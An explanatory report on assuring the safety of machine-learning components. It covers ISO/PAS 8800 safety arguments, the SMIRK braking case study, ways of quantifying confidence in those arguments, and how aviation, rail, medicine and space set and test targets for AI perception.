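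Field use can also reveal a hazard that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the image. The hazard analysis had not included this error, so no requirement limited it, and the developers had to restart from the hazard analysis.

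## What argument shows that the measures work together?

If a car misses too many stop signs, its developers may retrain the network, add a map of known signs and lower the car's speed in fog. Tests can show the effect of each measure, but clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an argument that the chosen combination is effective. The argument has to cover which errors each measure addresses, whether the measures interfere with each other, and which errors remain.

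### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They start with a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. GSN has six main elements:

| Element | What it holds | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car misses at most 20 in 10,000 stop signs |
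| Strategy | How the goal breaks down | Argue over each cause of missed signs |
| Context | Conditions in which the claim holds | British roads, up to 30 mph |
| Assumption | Something taken as true here | The hazard analysis set the right limit |
| Justification | Why a step is reasonable | Earlier tests traced most misses to these causes |
| Solution | Evidence | Results on fresh images of worn signs |

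Another symbol marks a goal as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support. The diagram makes gaps easy to see, but a complete diagram can still contain a false claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN gives little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

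### Patterns for machine learning

An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a project. Paterson and colleagues provide one for each of the six AMLAS stages:

| Stage | Main claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | Arguments about development and deployment |
| Requirements | The model satisfies those requirements during development | Valid machine learning requirements, and a model that meets them |
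| Data | The data is sufficient | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal tests and the development log |
| Verification | The model satisfies each machine learning requirement | Independent tests and, where possible, formal proofs |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is in the system | Platform checks, integration tests and monitoring |

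Hawkins builds the BSI stop-sign argument in five fragments, one for each of the first five stages. The argument has no fragment for deployment, although the scoping pattern relies on deployment for half of its support. Paterson and colleagues fill this gap by repeating the verification tests on the car's hardware.

The patterns follow the order of development, so a reviewer can confirm that the data, training and testing were acceptable without learning how the car handles a faded sign. Paterson and colleagues require developers who combine training techniques in a new way to demonstrate that the combination still works as expected, but the learning pattern has no separate claim for this. None of the six patterns covers whether a better network and a map make up for each other's weaknesses.

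### An argument about missed stop signs

An argument organised by cause answers that question more directly. The earlier limit of one missed sign in 500 is the same as 20 in 10,000. Suppose that the original detector misses 100 in 10,000, and that engineers have traced every miss to a cause. All the figures here are illustrative:

| Cause | Missed at first | Measure | Evidence of its effect | Still missed | Missed with the map as well |
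|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn or damaged sign | 40 | Training images of worn signs (development) | Old and new networks tested on the same fresh set of worn signs | 12 | 1 |
| Fog or heavy rain | 30 | Lower speed in poor visibility (architectural) | Test drives with and without the speed rule | 9 | 0.2 |
| Sign hidden by branches or a lorry | 20 | Only the map | – | 20 | 3 |
| Temporary sign at roadworks | 10 | Training images of roadworks (development) | Old and new networks tested at new roadworks | 5 | 5 |
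| Total | 100 | | | 46 | 9.2 |

The map is an architectural measure that applies to every row. Engineers measure its effect by checking whether it contains each sign the network still misses, and they keep the results separate for each cause.

In GSN, the top goal is that the car misses at most 20 in 10,000 signs. Six smaller goals support it, and four of them state the limits in the last column. The fifth is that unlisted causes add no more than 10 misses per 10,000 signs, which brings the total to 19.2. By the 3/p rule, showing that the fifth goal is met takes about 3,000 randomly chosen signs without a miss from an unlisted cause.

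That is twice as many signs as a direct test of the top goal would need, since 1,500 signs without a miss would support a limit of 20 in 10,000. So developers who break the misses down by cause still have to search for causes they have overlooked. But the breakdown helps them decide where to work next, because more than half of the remaining known misses involve temporary signs. Developers could, for instance, make the car slow down at roadworks or avoid them.

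The sixth goal is that the measures do not cause new harm or weaken each other. A map may make the car stop at a sign that is no longer there, and a car that slows down in fog is easier to hit from behind. Retraining on worn signs may make the network worse at reading hidden ones. Developers have to test the complete car for these effects, because testing each measure alone on the errors it was meant to fix does not reveal them.

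### Three ways to claim too much

Suppose the developers also add code that increases the contrast of each image. This code recovers 10 of the 40 worn signs when tested on the original network, and retraining recovers 28. If the 10 signs are among the 28, the car still misses 12. Adding the two results would count those 10 signs twice and give only 2 remaining misses. The developers can avoid this error by testing both measures together, and then removing each in turn to see what it contributes.

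Multiplying the two failure rates causes a different error. If the map lacks 2% of all stop signs, and the network misses 46 in 10,000, multiplying gives 46 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9 misses per 10,000. The table has 9.2, ten times as many, because the map tends to lack the same signs that the network misses. The map has no temporary signs, and branches that hide a sign from the car may also have hidden it from the vehicle that made the map. As with two networks that share errors, the developers need to know how often the backup fails when it is needed.

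Errors that persist from frame to frame have the same effect. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) calculates the risk of a braking system by assuming that the results of its check for unfamiliar images are independent over time. The paper acknowledges that independence is not feasible in a practical system, partly because the car's own actions affect which images it receives next.

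Completing a process step also doesn't show that it reduced risk. In the BSI example, the developers make synthetic images using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Adding these images helps to satisfy the requirement for data on every combination of conditions, but it doesn't show that the car misses fewer signs. If a network misses 50 of 1,000 real signs in rain both before and after training on synthetic rain, the developers have completed the step without reducing the number of missed signs.

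If developers use the same formula to add fog to the training and test images, a good score may only show that the network has learned the formula. The argument can still mention augmentation as a reason to expect improvement, but any figure for that improvement has to come from a comparison on real images.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 expects from numbers and from reasoning

ISO/PAS 8800 uses both numerical criteria and written justification. Hawkins explains that it requires pass and fail criteria for each test case, in addition to the error rates that should be derived from vehicle-level requirements. These numbers determine whether the detector passes. Developers must then explain why the refined requirements are reasonable and the measures sufficient. No test result can show that 20 missed signs in 10,000 is the right limit, or that the test routes resemble the roads where the car will drive.

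Some topics, such as value alignment, depend mostly on reasoning. Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour agree with human values. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sorts the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for this, classing ethical frameworks and written specifications of values as qualitative and robustness testing as quantitative. A robustness test may show that a system follows its instructions consistently, but someone still has to argue that the instructions were right.

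The argument is also meant to influence the design. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a life cycle that begins with constructing the assurance argument and defining the AI safety requirements. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues find that car companies often assemble the argument from finished documents just before release instead. They warn that the argument is then built around whatever evidence is available. For example, a stop-sign team that already has an mAP score will be tempted to argue from mAP. If the team had drawn the table of causes first, it would have known to collect images of roadworks.

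### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but anyone can inspect the one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and full argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believed it was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it. The work predates ISO/PAS 8800, and its detector is several generations old.

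SMIRK operates on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The autoencoder compresses the part of the image around the detection and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. A rule engine then rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

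The check is there to prevent braking for things that aren't people. Borg and colleagues tested the system on 208,884 images that the developers had not used:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
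| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK produces too many false detections without the check. With the check on, it meets every limit that Borg and colleagues applied, and they conclude that it satisfies all its requirements. The last row does not support that conclusion, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the check on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

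The check removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, so it rejected nine images of real pedestrians for each false detection it removed. This may still be reasonable, because the driver can brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing if the car brakes by itself. Borg and colleagues make this distinction in their hazard analysis but don't use it to calculate how many extra misses would be acceptable.

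The extra misses are also concentrated on one of the three simulated characters in the test images, who are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. Borg and colleagues report these under "males", but he is the only man in the test data, and the training data contained no construction workers. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. If a third of the images at that range show him, SMIRK misses him in more than 8% of them, which is over the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues analyse children as the most troublesome group and find that SMIRK meets the limits for children.

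The autoencoder rejected things that do not look like the training data, as designed, but it cannot tell an unfamiliar object from a person in unfamiliar clothes. An argument organised by cause would have had a row for "unusual clothing", and that row would have listed the autoencoder as a measure that makes things worse.

Borg and colleagues also ran 25 complete braking scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. In one collision, the pedestrian was 20 metres ahead and running towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. The car had slowed only to 15.99 metres a second when it hit her. The paper doesn't explain why the speed barely changed, although they would have taken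 about a second to meet and a second of full braking should have slowed the car much more.

Liability also affected the case. The industrial partners were so reluctant to be linked to the case that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

Later researchers have used SMIRK mainly as a starting point. *PCICF* (2025) finds SMIRK's 4,928 pedestrian scenarios unrepresentative of city junctions because each has only one pedestrian, and extends them to groups of up to three in a dataset called MoreSMIRK. This finding doesn't refute the original safety case, which made no claims about cities, but it shows that little of the evidence would carry over if somebody wanted to use the system there.

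### Looking for reasons the claim could be false

A reviewer could have found the construction worker case by asking how the claim about the check might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a framework developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes that question part of the argument. It uses claims, arguments and evidence, much as GSN does, and adds defeaters, which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim. Developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

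Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. The rejected construction worker is a rebutting defeater for the claim that SMIRK's check makes the car safer. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt a claim but doesn't show that it is false. For example, Borg and colleagues tested false braking only with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so their results provide very little evidence about whether SMIRK would brake for a deer.

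Assurance 2.0 also limits arguments to five kinds of step: making a claim more precise, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, calculating a value, or bringing in evidence. A side claim must justify each step. For example, when Hawkins replaces the three stop-sign requirements with an mAP of 0.90, the side claim would be that the two are equivalent. Stating that claim explicitly makes it easier to think of a counterexample, such as a detector that scores 0.995 and is still unacceptable.

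The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which Chen and colleagues describe as confidence that no credible new information would overturn. Developers can't know that they have reached this state, so in practice it means that they have searched thoroughly and can answer every defeater they found. How thorough the search is depends on who does it. Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters in workshops with outside experts, which is probably more productive than asking the people who built the system.

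Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, want a more systematic search because they find that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that an argument covers everything relevant. Their template divides development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and examines each step under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. They present this as a route to completeness. The headings can prompt good questions but can't guarantee them. For example, "material" might lead a team to examine its training images, but it could still forget about high-visibility jackets.

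### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

Suppose developers are 95% confident in each of the six goals in the stop-sign argument. If their doubts about the goals are independent, they can be 74% confident (0.95⁶) that all six hold. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can only add the six 5% doubts together, which leaves at least 70% confidence. If the doubts all come from one source, such as unrepresentative test routes, the overall confidence is 95%. It therefore depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which nobody has measured.

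The combined confidence also depends on how the developers divide the argument into goals. If they split the goal for worn signs into ten, one for each type of damage, and are 95% confident in each, the figure that assumes independence drops from 74% to 46%, even though the car is the same and the argument is more careful. Methods for calculating confidence include adjustable weights that can correct for this, but someone has to choose the weights.

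Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. They expect developers to take a qualitative approach in many cases, dealing with defeaters until none is a significant source of doubt and then judging the confidence to be "adequate".

Graydon and Holloway reviewed the numerical methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They doubted that methods requiring substantial effort for each step would be feasible, and found "no empirical evidence of scalability" in the papers they examined.

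Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that effort for three methods. The Bayesian method asks for a probability for each piece of evidence and weights for each step. The Dempster-Shafer method asks for two ratings for each piece of evidence, one for how acceptable it is and one for how sure the assessor is of that rating. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, uses nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain" and written rules for combining them. For an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average of six published cases, they estimate:

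| Method | Decisions, typical case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, typical case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian | 480 | 971 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 | 34 |

Two or three days of work would be a small part of the effort that goes into a safety case, so the typical figures partly answer Graydon and Holloway. But they asked for empirical evidence, whereas Diemert and Weber calculated the hours from a model and chose the time for each decision by intuition. The typical case also assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five. The study estimates only effort, so it offers no evidence that the resulting confidence figures are accurate.

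The estimate depends mostly on the time allowed for judging evidence. About 11 of the 13 hours for Certus assume that an assessor needs five minutes for each of 132 pieces of evidence. At half an hour each, the total would be about 68 hours. Five minutes is enough to confirm that somebody signed a test report, but probably not to notice that SMIRK's report applies a limit of 3% where the requirement is 1%.

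## How do aviation, rail, medicine and space handle the same task?

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. Engineers who put neural networks into aircraft, trains, hospitals and satellites follow other rules, but they must also set a limit on dangerous errors, decide how much of it the AI must meet and explain why the AI can meet it. The sectors differ most in how they set the limit. Aviation engineers base it on how bad a failure would be, while railway engineers can base it on how well a human driver performs.

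### Aviation: severity sets the level

Aviation engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen to the aircraft and its occupants if a function failed. The severity determines how often the failure may occur and how rigorously engineers must develop the function, which they express as a development assurance level (DAL). For large aeroplanes, the usual figures are:

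| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

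The No Entry sign alert that Pai analysed is an easy case because losing it is only a minor failure, so level D is enough.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed a prototype collision-avoidance system that advises an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. The system replaces a lookup table with 45 small neural networks, which cuts the memory needed from over 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. That saving is a practical reason to use networks. The developers can also compare the networks' outputs with the intended answers in the table, whereas developers of a stop-sign detector have no such table.

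Engineers commonly develop the collision-avoidance software in today's airliners to level B, but the planned aviation standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, finds that AI has great potential in collision avoidance but that it is uncertain how to certify it.

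### The planned aviation standard

SAE International, an engineering society, calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing the standard, describes Draft 7. Engineers draw a boundary around a "machine learning constituent", which contains one or more models and the data processing they need. The constituent is close to what ISO/PAS 8800 calls an AI system. Engineers apply the new process inside the boundary and conventional methods outside it.

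Developers may use the draft only for models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to level C. The committee explains the cap as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also roughly matches what testing can show. By the 3/p rule, supporting the level C limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or one year for 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For the level B limit of 10⁻⁷, the same fleet would need 100 years.

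The cap applies to the item that contains the model, and that item may be only one part of a function. Under ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers can split responsibility for preventing a catastrophic failure condition between independent parts, with one at level A and the others no lower than C. A level C network with a level A monitor therefore seems possible if the network's errors alone cannot cause anything worse than a major failure. ASIL decomposition, used for cars, has no such floor, so engineers can pair an ASIL D monitor with a QM network.

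The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified, or neither. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance within accepted error limits. These positions are consistent only if a network that may miss a tenth of its images, like Pai's sign detector, counts as correct. The rest of the aircraft then has to compensate for those misses.

The committee originally planned to publish the standard, ED-324, at the end of 2024, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on human factors and information security, which the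 draft leaves out, have the same target date. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own framework, in which developers analyse whether the AI is trustworthy, assure the learning process, address human factors and mitigate the remaining risk. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published on 6 March 2024. Issue 02 covers Level 1, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which a person and an AI system work as a team.

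In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this framework, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA will add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these generic specifications to each area of aviation. EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The Council gave final approval to simpler EU rules on AI in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

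*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into specifications for its machine learning component. Car makers face the same gap with ISO/PAS 8800.

### Rail: as good as which driver?

A driverless train on open track must detect people and obstacles ahead. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, railway companies can show that a risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the new system with one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

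Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can serve as the system against which an automated one is compared. The automated system and the driver must have similar functions and interfaces. Experts agree that a colour camera is similar enough to an eye, but lidar is not, so developers who add lidar need a further justification, even if it makes the train safer.

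safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train, set the target "overall as good as driver". Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, translates this into a 1% probability of failure on demand, which means that the system may miss one obstacle in 100. The project chose a rate per obstacle because regional trains rarely meet one. Supporting it takes about 300 obstacles without a miss. If a train meets one obstacle a day, the target is about 4,000 times more lenient than the hourly limit that Gleirscher and colleagues used.

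Estimates of how well drivers perform vary even more. An earlier project, ATO-RISK, calculated error probabilities with two methods, which its researchers explain in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (Oetting and Milius, 2023). Tagiew and Balaji cite accident records from an undisclosed European region:

| Basis | What it measures | Driver's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinzen's method, adjusted | Errors in dealing with a clearly recognisable obstacle | 0.1% |
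| RARA, a British railway method | The same | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Accident records, good visibility | Collisions the driver could not avoid | About 72% |
| Accident records, all conditions | Collisions the driver could not avoid | About 88% |

The figures differ so much mainly because a driver can see an obstacle and still hit it. In German field tests, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and under 60 metres at night. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a one-second reaction can stop within 240 metres only from speeds below about 75 km/h, and within 60 metres only from below 36 km/h. From 160 km/h it needs about a kilometre.

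A miss rate alone is a poor way to compare AI with a driver. A system that missed 5% of obstacles but detected the rest in time to stop would avoid far more collisions than drivers do, yet it would fail the 1% target. Meanwhile, a system with a driver's eyesight could meet the target but still detect most people too late to avoid hitting them. However, Zeller ties what counts as a correct detection to the definition of the safety function, so developers could count only detections that leave enough room to brake.

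Hinzen's method tends to overstate human error. This is cautious when the driver is a safeguard, but it makes the target too lenient when AI only has to match the driver, so the ATO-RISK project halved the figures.

Simulator data have not settled the question. Tagiew and Balaji present 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. The published data include reaction times but not the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is needed for a 1% target. Drivers on some routes met eight cubes in about half an hour, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary shift.

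Developers also have to decide whom the system must detect. ATO-RISK set no numerical target for trespassers or people attempting suicide because German law forbids them to be on the track, although the system should still detect them as well as it can. Children, disabled people and people who fall onto the track by accident require an explicit risk analysis. A camera can't tell why someone is on the track, so in practice the strictest requirement has to apply to everyone. For trains entering a station, the researchers instead adopted a code of practice used on Nuremberg's driverless metro. The code requires SIL 1 and uses a ball 30 centimetres across as the test obstacle.

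The safe.trAIn rail design merges the results of two AI detectors and one non-AI detector. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) organises the safety case around 22 concerns about AI. It reports that the project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data or with unreliability in unusual cases, and that it did not address the network's uncertainty. According to *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), the project ended in March 2025 with two project-specific standards. Railways still have no established standard for AI perception, and the planned amendment to EN 50716 will not supply one.

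### Medicine: the clinician as a safety measure

Many medical AI systems advise a clinician, who makes the decision. If developers rely on the clinician to catch the AI's errors, they have allocated a safety duty to a person. Like any other safety duty, it needs a stated requirement and evidence that the requirement is met.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to England's health service. Under this advisory guidance, manufacturers should write safety requirements for human factors, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. Clinicians should help describe the setting, write the requirements, judge the data and test the system in practice. The manufacturer and the hospital should agree who monitors the system and who manages changes. NHS Digital last edited the guidance on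 2 February 2023.

The prostate cancer system mentioned earlier, which marked too little of the diseased tissue, illustrates the difficulty. A pathologist who examines only the marked area will confirm the cancer there but miss the rest of it. To catch the error, the pathologist has to examine the whole image, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

How many errors the AI may make depends on how many the clinician catches. Suppose the two together may miss at most one cancer in 100, and the clinician never overrules a correct detection:

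| Share of the AI's misses that the clinician also misses | Cancers the AI may miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

A developer might use the first row because clinicians working alone miss 5% of cancers. That assumes that the cancers the AI misses are no harder for clinicians to detect than others, and that the AI's answer does not influence the clinician. Neither assumption is likely to hold. A faint tumour is hard for both the AI and the clinician to detect, and a result of "no cancer" gives a busy clinician a reason to stop looking.

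Clinicians also rarely encounter errors. If 2% of patients have cancer and the AI misses 4% of those cases, one image in 1,250 contains a missed cancer. A clinician who reads 50 images a day encounters one about every five weeks, and would encounter them less often with a better AI. People can also get a check wrong when asked a direct question, as when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals.

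NHS Digital gives no figure for how often clinicians catch AI errors, so developers have to measure it. They can mix images with known AI errors into clinicians' ordinary work. To support the 5% in the first row, clinicians would have to catch about 60 such errors without missing any.

The guidance also lists trust as a property that manufacturers may have to achieve. More trust could make automation bias worse, so a safer requirement is that clinicians trust the system where it is reliable and check it closely elsewhere. Rare conditions are an obvious place to check, because if a rare variant makes up 1% of cancers, an AI that misses every case of it can still find 99% of cancers overall.

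### Space: a wildfire detector and its deadline

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, describe a network from the ACTIONS project that finds fires in satellite images. The design has eight small satellites, which send text alerts to the ground for the fire service to assess. The example region is Oregon. The system has four safety requirements:

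| Requirement | Allocated partly to the network? |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Yes |
| Inform emergency services within three hours of its start | No |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures | Yes |
| Raise no more than 52 false alerts a month | Yes |

Hawkins and colleagues did not assign the deadline to the network, because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly the satellite can send data. This is sensible, since training the network cannot change when a satellite passes.

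But the network does affect whether the system meets the deadline. It runs on the satellite because 30 alerts take 0.12 seconds to send, while 30 full images take eight minutes. It also has to process a frame every five seconds to keep up. Most importantly, the developers excluded night images from its scope, and their morning images start at 7 am. If a fire starts at 8 pm, the network is not required to detect it for the next 11 hours, however often the satellites pass. The network should therefore have had a share of the deadline, including a time limit per frame and a requirement to work at night.

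The limit of 52 false alerts a month is too high. It comes from NASA's existing fire service and covers the whole United States, but the project applies it to Oregon alone. Oregon has about 2.6% of the country's area, so a proportional limit would be between one and two a month.

The tests were also small for such a target. The developers found no false detections in 1,000 image tiles, but one satellite frame contains about 1,400 tiles. By the 3/p rule, their result supports an upper limit of about four false detections per frame. At that rate, the satellite would use up the monthly allowance in about a minute.

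In later simulated passes over Oregon, the number of false detections depended on how reviewers interpreted shades of blue in the images. They counted none on the most generous reading, 27 on a moderate one and 96 on the strictest. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network met the limit on the first two readings and narrowly missed it on the third. However, the counts come from simulated passes, not a month of operation. If one pass produced the 27, two such passes would exceed the limit.

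A team from another organisation chose the verification images, and the developers did not know which ones contained fires. The network produced many false detections in every urban image. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recorded urban areas as a limitation of use, although the original scope included them. This restriction is honest, but it makes the component less useful, because fires at the edge of a town threaten the most people. The component had not flown when they published the safety case.

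### Targets, roles, review and updates

| | Aviation | Rail | Medicine | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour at level C | 1% of obstacles missed | Set for each use | 95% of captured fires found |
| Tests without a failure for 95% confidence | 300,000 flight hours | 300 obstacles | Depends on the target | 60 fires |
| Role of the AI | Assists or works with people under EASA's proposal | Replaces the driver's lookout, alongside a non-AI detector | Often advises a clinician | Alerts a fire service that has other information |
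| Independent review | Certification authority | Independent assessment of the safety case | As in AMLAS, with clinicians involved | Verification images from another organisation |
| Learning after release | Not allowed in the draft standard | Retraining, with an updated safety case | Changes agreed by manufacturer and hospital | Possible software updates from the ground |

The gap between the aviation and rail targets depends on how often trains meet obstacles. If a train meets one every 1,000 hours, missing 1% of them gives 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, the same figure as aviation's level C. If it meets one a day, the rate is about 40 times higher.

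An independent reviewer can either read the argument or choose the tests. In the ACTIONS case, tests chosen by an outsider revealed the urban failures. Conventional aviation software requires less independence at lower assurance levels. Under the DO-178C standard, developers must meet 30 of 71 objectives with independence at level A, but only 5 of 62 at level C. If the machine learning standard follows the same pattern, networks will enter aircraft at a level where few checks have to be independent.

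None of these approaches relies on a network that keeps learning by itself in service. A fixed network can still become less reliable as its surroundings change, so NHS Digital asks manufacturers for a specific safety requirement on data drift. In safe.trAIn, Zeller and Schnitzer set aside the concern that the obstacles themselves might change, reasoning that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. However, people's clothes and vehicles will change, and an unfamiliar construction worker made SMIRK's safety check reject real pedestrians.

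## Can requirements be allocated inside large pretrained and end-to-end models?

A requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames can only be allocated to a part of the car that detects them, and an end-to-end driving model has no such part. It is a network, or several networks trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, describes a model that outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. Testers can't tell from those points whether the model recognised a stop sign, because it may have slowed for another reason, such as the car in front slowing or drivers in its training data usually slowing at similar junctions.

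The vehicle's engineers can still pass requirements down to the AI system as a whole. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 adds this step to the older life cycle. The difficulty is with clause 10, which requires developers to allocate those requirements to components. If the system has only one component, this allocation adds nothing, and the model inherits something close to the vehicle's own safety goal. The standard doesn't rule out such a design. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that the standard specifies what developers must achieve but not how.

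Some of these models are also built on a language model that another company trained on data the carmaker can't inspect. Developers may then know which requirement to set but very little about the part that has to meet it.

### The case for joining the parts

If a perception component reports pedestrians only above a confidence of 0.8 and scores a shape at the kerb at 0.79, the planning component receives nothing and the car keeps its speed. A jointly trained model can pass on the weak evidence, so the car can slow down a little. *Alpamayo-R1* argues more generally that end-to-end training removes hand-built interfaces and lets developers optimise the whole chain for driving. Optimising for driving could also avoid a weakness of mAP, which counts a missed sign the same whether or not the car needed to stop for it.

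Hand-written rules were a problem too. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company's earlier modular design was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a British company that has built end-to-end systems since 2017, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. When Wayve started, most competitors had huge hand-written programs with code for each unusual case, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, argues for a different design at General Motors (GM) but accepts that end-to-end models generalise well and can learn from unlabelled driving records.

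There is less evidence that joining the parts makes a car safer. NVIDIA reports that, in simulation, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often than a baseline model and had 25% fewer close encounters. But the baseline was also an end-to-end model, though it didn't write out its reasoning, so the result doesn't compare joined parts with separate ones. NVIDIA also describes current end-to-end models as fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where training examples are scarce.

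### The case for keeping them apart

If a car with separate components runs a stop sign, engineers can check the log to see whether the detector missed the sign, the tracker dropped it, or the decision component received it but didn't brake. Each failure violates a different requirement and needs a different repair. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits modular designs with easier debugging, targeted improvements and independently replaceable parts.

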